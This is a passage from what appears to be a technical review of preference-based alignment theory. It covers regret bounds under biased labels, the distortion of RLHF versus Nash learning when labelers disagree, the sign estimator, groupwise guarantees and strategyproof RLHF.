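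The √ε bound also contains the omitted factors H² and d^(3/2). With ten steps, ten features and 1% corruption, it is about 316, which exceeds the largest possible loss under the paper's assumptions, about 63. Mandal and colleagues have tested the approach only in preliminary grid-world simulations, and they leave fine-tuning language models to future work.

### Bias on a hard subset of prompts

Labels may be reliable on most prompts but misleading on a few difficult ones. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, proposes a lower bound for this case with three parameters:

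- α, the share of prompts that are hard,
- ε, the size of the bias in the labels on those prompts, and
- γ, the average reward lost by using the best policy for the wrong one of two possible worlds.

The two worlds have different rewards only on the hard prompts, where they disagree about which answer is better. On all other prompts the labels are coin tosses. The theorem says that after n rounds, any learner loses at least

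(γ/4) · exp(−nακ(ε)), where κ(ε) = 4ε · atanh(2ε),

in one of the worlds. (This κ is a measure of information, not the inverse slope.) The proof bounds the KL divergence between the labels in the two worlds by nακ(ε) and concludes that the learner must sometimes guess the wrong world.

The proof doesn't match the paper's definition of the labels. Under that definition, a label on a hard prompt favours the truly better answer with probability 1/2 + ε in the first world and 1/2 − ε in the second. Suppose there are two answers, A and B, and that A is better in the first world and B in the second. With ε = 0.1, labels in the first world favour A 60% of the time. Labels in the second world favour B only 40% of the time, so they also favour A 60% of the time. The labels have the same distribution in both worlds, so the divergence is zero.

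The stated inequality is still true, but it greatly understates the problem. If the rewards in the two worlds mirror each other, any learner loses at least γ/2 in one of them, however many labels it collects. The example of short and long answers has the same kind of floor. If an ideal judge would favour the better answer 60% of the time, the labels in the second world are off by 0.2 on hard prompts. With α = 5%, that averages 0.01 per prompt, the constant bias that made Shi and colleagues' bound linear.

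The calculation in the proof instead applies to labels that favour the truly better answer with probability 1/2 + ε in both worlds. Such labels are noisy but correct on average, and the lower bound shrinks quickly towards zero as n grows. With α = 5% and ε = 0.1, it falls from 0.17γ after 100 rounds to 0.004γ after 1,000. The paper's subtitle, "Why the Gap Always Wins", doesn't follow from this bound.

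Gaikwad also considers an oracle that identifies the hard prompts. The learner collects labels only on those prompts and takes a majority vote to decide which world it is in. According to the theorem, it can reduce its expected loss to η after drawing about

log(γ/η) / (2αε²)

prompts. For η = γ/100 and the same α and ε, that is about 4,600 prompts, of which about 230 are hard and need a label. This works if the labels are correct on average. It fails under the paper's own definition, because the majority favours A in both worlds. The oracle reveals where the labels are biased but not in which direction.

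Identifying the hard prompts would still be useful if the developer could send them to a more reliable judge. If that judge favours the better answer 60% of the time, 230 judgments are enough to reduce the expected loss to γ/100. This number is small because the learner has only two worlds to choose between. If the direction of the bias varied across hard prompts, the developer would need reliable judgments on each kind of hard prompt.

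## When the people giving feedback disagree

People can label honestly and each follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, yet still want different things. The methods for biased labels don't address this case because they treat disagreement as error about one true objective. The natural goal is then a policy with high average utility across the population, but pooled comparisons may not contain enough information to find one.

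### One reward for two groups

In this example, each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1. 60% of people value output x at 0.2 and output y at 0, while the other 40% value x at 0 and y at 1. Everyone's choices have sharpness β = 10, so a utility gap of 0.2 is a reward gap of 2 in the Bradley–Terry model.

The first group picks x 88% of the time and the second almost never does, so x wins about 53% of all comparisons. But the average utility of x is 0.12, and that of y is 0.40. A learner that fits a single reward ranks x first. If it then always gives x, it loses 0.28 in average utility per round, or 280,000 over a million rounds. More labels don't correct the ranking, because they only make the estimate of x's 53% win rate more precise.

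No other method could do better with these labels alone. If everyone valued x above y by 0.011, x would win just as often, and x would be the right choice. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the same ambiguity arises for any nonlinear link, because the link distorts the size of people's preferences before they are averaged.

A mixture of Bradley–Terry choosers generally doesn't follow the Bradley–Terry model, because pooling averages the win probabilities, whereas the model requires the log-odds to add across comparisons. Suppose everybody values a third output z at 0. It loses to x 72.8% of the time and to y 70.0% of the time, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts that x beats y 53.5% of the time. The true figure is 52.8%. Other mixtures depart much further from the model and can even produce cycles, but here it would take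 about 25,000 labels on x and y to detect the difference. A single reward can therefore fit the pooled labels almost perfectly and still rank x above y, even though y's average utility is more than three times that of x.

### What the fitted reward counts

An unrestricted fitted reward ranks outputs by their average win rate, a method voting theorists call the Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues made the connection to RLHF in 2023. The Borda count favours outputs that many people find acceptable over outputs that fewer people value highly.

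The ranking also depends on how many versions of an answer are in the data. If a language model produces twenty paraphrases of one answer, each counts as a separate opponent, and any answer that beats them moves up. According to Halpern and colleagues, Procaccia and colleagues correct this by giving less weight to answers with close neighbours, though a developer must first decide what counts as close. Restricting the reward class adds another problem. Ge and colleagues proved that a linear reward fitted to people's choices can rank an answer below one that everyone likes less.

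*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) describes the same aggregation at the level of individual people. Suppose each person's utility is linear in known features, with that person's own weights, and feature differences in the data are normally distributed. The fitted weights are then proportional to an average of everyone's weights, with each person's weights multiplied by the average slope of the logistic link at their choices. For someone with strong preferences, those choices usually fall on the flat part of the link, so the multiplier is small.

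The paper goes too far in concluding that the people who care most end up ignored. The multiplier falls roughly in inverse proportion to the strength of a person's preferences, so their influence levels off instead of vanishing. With one feature, raising a person's weight from 2 to 10 increases their influence by about 30%. The fitted reward therefore comes close to giving each decided person one vote, however much is at stake for them.

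### Distortion, and the loss that no method avoids

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage by a ratio. The distortion of a method is the best average utility that any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average utility that the method achieves with unlimited comparisons, in the worst case over all populations. In the example with x and y, the ratio is 3.3. If the best average utility is U and the ratio is D, the loss per round is

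U · (1 − 1/D).

Any ratio above 1 therefore means linear regret. A large ratio can still mean a small loss, though, if U is small.

Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person supplies one comparison and there are many outputs, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β).

This is close to 1 for small β, where the link is nearly linear, and close to β/2 for large β. At β = 10 it is 5.0.

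The proof constructs a case in which every label is equally likely to go either way. A minority values one special output at 1 and the rest at 0, and the majority values the special output at 0 and each of the others at a small number h. The minority is just large enough that the special output wins exactly half of its comparisons. The other outputs also tie with one another, so the labels don't show which output is special, and a learner can only guess. The table shows the loss from a wrong guess at β = 10.

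| h | Size of minority | Average utility of special output | Average utility of any other | Ratio | Loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 46% | 0.459 | 0.135 | 3.4 | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | 32% | 0.316 | 0.068 | 4.6 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 5% | 0.048 | 0.010 | 5.0 | 0.04 |

The ratio approaches its limit only as h goes to zero, when there is hardly any utility to lose. Regret is largest near h = 0.25. As β grows, the largest loss in this construction approaches 1/2 per round.

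Asking each person for two comparisons could help, because someone who prefers the special output to one alternative will probably prefer it to another. But the method has to use this correlation. Gölz and colleagues extend the lower bound to every method that rarely picks an output that loses to all others. RLHF and Nash learning are both such methods. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences in some linear models.

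### Why Nash learning is optimal and RLHF is not

The upper bounds compare the link with straight lines. At β = 10, a person's probability of choosing an output rises by 2.5 per unit of utility when the gap is tiny, but a full gap of 1 raises it by only 0.5. Weak preferences thus move win rates up to five times as much, per unit of utility, as strong ones. Writing U(a) for average utility, this gives, for every population,

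P(a beats b) − 1/2 ≤ (β/4) · U(a) − (σ(β) − 1/2) · U(b).

Nash learning looks for a policy that no permitted policy beats more than half the time. Let a be an output from that policy and b one from the policy with the highest average utility. The left-hand side is then at least zero on average, so the best average utility is at most (β/4)/(σ(β) − 1/2) times that of Nash learning, which equals the lower bound. The argument works for any distribution of comparisons and any limit on the KL divergence, since it only requires the set of permitted policies to be convex.

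Even with this guarantee, Nash learning can miss the best output. In the example with x and y, it also gives x, because x wins most comparisons.

Without a KL limit, RLHF gives the output with the highest Borda count, which may never have beaten the best output directly. The proof therefore has to compare both outputs with the average output in the data. This uses the inequality twice and squares the factor, so the distortion is at most 25 at β = 10. Gölz and colleagues also construct populations where RLHF's distortion is close to β for large β, about twice that of Nash learning.

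These results hold for one prompt with a finite list of outputs. With limited data, the guarantee for Nash learning loses a further amount of order

(1/(β · μ_min)) · √(log(mn)/n),

where n people give one comparison each, m is the number of outputs and μ_min is the probability of the rarest one in the data. If that probability is 0.1%, β = 10, m = 100 and constants are 1, bringing this error down to 0.01 takes about 2.6 billion comparisons.

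### The exponential bound and its cause

A KL limit can make RLHF much worse. The following example, again with β = 10, adapts the construction of Gölz and colleagues.

| Output | Utility to 99.97% of people | Utility to 0.03% | Average utility | Share of outputs in the data | Share under reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.01% | about half |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0.0003 | 0.01% | about half |
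| c | 1 | 0 | 0.9997 | 99.98% | almost zero |

Both a and b nearly always lose to c, but the minority makes b win slightly more often, 0.035% of the time against 0.027% for a. Almost all comparisons involving a or b are against c, so b gets the higher fitted reward. When people compare a and b directly, a wins 73% of the time, but these comparisons are too rare to reverse the fitted ranking.

A KL limit of log 2 allows the policy to move nearly all its probability to a or to b, but not a useful amount to c, which the reference policy hardly ever gives. RLHF therefore gives b almost every time and achieves about 0.0003 when 0.10 is possible, a ratio of over 300. Because the minority can shrink like e^−β as choices become sharper, the distortion grows exponentially in β.

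The regret tells a milder story. The loss here is 0.10 per round, less than in the example with x and y. In this family of examples a is worth 1/β to the majority, so as β rises the loss shrinks while the distortion explodes. (If the two outputs in each comparison are not drawn independently, the distortion of RLHF has no upper limit for a given β.)

Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the reference policy generates the comparisons. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026) show in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that the exponential loss disappears in this case. They analyse RLHF with reward clipping, which truncates the fitted rewards before optimising the policy. Let B be an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between an output's probability in the comparisons and its probability under the reference policy. For a representative range of KL penalties, the distortion is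 of order βB, up to logarithmic factors, and they prove a matching lower bound. When the two distributions are the same, the distortion is of order β, which is the best possible up to a constant factor.

If the distributions matched in the three-output example, nearly every informative comparison would be between a and b, and RLHF would choose a. A moderate mismatch does limited damage because B is a logarithm. If the probabilities differ by at most a factor of 100, B is 4.6. The result is a reason to collect fresh comparisons from the model about to be trained rather than reuse an old dataset from other models.

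| Method | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | at least about β/2 | at least about β/2 |
| Nash learning | about β/2 | about β/2 |
| RLHF | between about β and β²/4 | can be exponential in β |
| RLHF with clipping, comparisons from the reference policy | – | order β |

### Counting wins instead of fitting win rates

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias avoid the worst case by assuming that disagreement is symmetric. A person's utility for each output differs from the population average by some amount, and they assume that any set of these differences across all outputs is as likely as the same set with every sign reversed. Economists' standard model of varied tastes, in which people's weights follow a normal distribution, satisfies this assumption.

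When disagreement is symmetric, the majority prefers the output with the higher average utility. If two outputs have equal average utility, each wins half the time, and raising the average utility of one lifts its win rate above 50%. A learner can therefore rank outputs using only whether each win rate is above or below 50%. The sign estimator chooses the reward that ranks as many labelled pairs correctly as possible, ignoring the size of the reward gaps. The usual log loss also fits the size of each win rate, which Aouad and colleagues show can bias the result even when disagreement is symmetric.

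For linear utilities in d features and n comparisons, Aouad and colleagues prove that the angle between the estimated and true average weights is of order (d/n)^(1/3), up to other problem-dependent factors. At this rate, halving the angle takes eight times as many comparisons, compared with four times at the √(d/n) rate of ordinary maximum likelihood under a correct model. The theorem also assumes that feature differences are bounded and spread continuously around zero. Maximising the number of correct rankings exactly is computationally hard, so the practical version replaces the step between right and wrong with a smooth curve and gradually sharpens it.

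Their experiment used 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each was to prefer one answer over the other in 43,834 pairs, and the researchers fitted a separate linear utility to each simulated person as the ground truth. The sign estimator reduced the angular error from 63° to 41° and disagreement with the average preference from 12% to 8%. It also did better than a method that sorts people into groups and fits a reward to each group. The simulated preferences weren't symmetric, so the method tolerates some violation of its symmetry assumption.

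The sign estimator fails under some violations of its assumptions. The paper motivates the method with a population in which most people mildly prefer one option and a minority strongly prefers another. With β = 1, suppose 70% of people value an option 1 more than the alternative and 30% value it 4 less. The option is worse by 0.5 on average but wins 52% of comparisons, so the sign estimator makes the same mistake as RLHF. It also picks x over y in the example at the start of this section.

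### A guarantee for each group

If the system knows something about its users, it can give different users different outputs. Giving x to the first group and y to the second yields an average utility of 0.52, compared with 0.40 for the best single output.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the Nash learning guarantee to many groups at once. The groups may overlap, so one person may be a parent, a coffee expert and over 60. Running Nash learning separately on each group would give that person several conflicting policies, and treating every combination of K groups as its own group could create 2^K learning problems. The paper's algorithm keeps one policy for each group and mixes the policies of all the groups a person belongs to. After each comparison, it updates those policies and their weights in the mixture.

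The method assumes a fixed prompt with m outputs, groups named in advance, and known membership both in training and in use. It takes one comparison from each of T people. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every group at once, the largest margin by which any permitted fixed policy beats the learned one is of order

√( (m − 1)(τ + log(K/δ)) / (T · p) ),

up to a very slowly growing term, where p is the group's share of the population and τ is the KL limit. This rate applies when the learner chooses one output in each pair from its current policy. With random pairs, m(m − 1)/2 replaces m − 1. If people also follow the Bradley–Terry model individually, every group's distortion approaches the optimal factor of about β/2.

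A second theorem gives a better bound for groups whose members mostly agree. Let R be the average utility that members lose when the group gets its best fixed policy instead of each member's favourite output. With unlimited data, the group's loss is at most (D − 1) · R, where D is the optimal distortion factor. At β = 10 and R = 0.02, this bound is 0.08. If all members share a favourite output and the KL limit permits it, R and the bound are both zero.

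The constants are so large that, for six outputs, six groups, τ = 0.5 and a group with 10% of the population, guaranteeing a margin of 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 3 million comparisons. The method did well with far fewer in two experiments that generated comparisons from known ratings. In the first, 3,369 people had rated four coffees. The distortion in the worst-off of six groups averaged 1.08 with the method, 1.28 with Nash learning and 1.12 when coffees were served at random, so Nash learning served at least one group worse than random choice did. In the second, a language model playing different personas had rated six answers to a question. The distortion averaged 1.07 with the method, 1.36 with Nash learning and 1.74 with random choice.

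In both comparisons, choices always followed the ratings, which means β is infinite and the theory gives no guarantee. The new method's advantage over Nash learning was similar with β = 4. The researchers chose the groups partly using a reserved sample of the ratings, so a developer with less informative groups should expect smaller gains.

### People who exaggerate

People may have a reason to misreport their preferences once they know that their labels decide whose preferences win. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies k people who each label n fixed comparisons and whose rewards are linear in d features. The aim is to maximise their average reward.

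Suppose one person's reward weights are (1, 0) and another's are (0, 1). Output a has features (1/2, 1/2) and output b has features (3/4, 0). If both people label honestly, a has the higher average reward, 0.5 against 0.375, and the first person gets 0.5. If the first person labels as though their weights were (1, −1), b has the higher average according to the labels, and that person gets 0.75. With other features, a single person can push the true average reward almost to zero by exaggerating how much they care about a feature nobody cares about.

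A method is strategyproof if honesty is always each person's best choice. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that every strategyproof method has a worst-case suboptimality of at least (k − 1)/k, even with unlimited data. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, under which strategyproof rules essentially have to follow one person's wishes or choose between two fixed options. For example, following a randomly chosen person is strategyproof. But suppose each of ten people has a favourite output worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else, while a compromise is worth 0.9 to everyone. The random choice then achieves an average of only 0.1. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that with linear utilities, one fixed model can give everyone the same expected welfare as this kind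 of random choice.

To avoid the lower bound, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that a policy can set its average value of each feature independently of the others. Their method fits a separate reward to each person, takes the median weight for each feature, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case value given the uncertainty in the fits. Exaggerating doesn't help much because a median doesn't change when an extreme value becomes more extreme. The remaining gain from lying is of order √(d/n), times a factor that depends on how well the person's comparisons cover every policy. The comparisons must cover every policy because a lie could lead the learner to any of them.

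If everyone is honest, the suboptimality is at most of order

√(d/k) + k · √(d/n),

up to logarithms, with a factor in the second term for how well each person's data cover the best policy. The second term falls to the size of the first only when n reaches k³. With 100 people, that is a million comparisons each.

The first term is the gap between the median and the average, and it shrinks with more people only if the two agree in the population. Symmetric disagreement would ensure that they agree, but the theorem's stated assumptions don't. In the example with x and y, the median person prefers x by 0.2, while the average preference favors y by 0.28. The median rule chooses x however many people take part.
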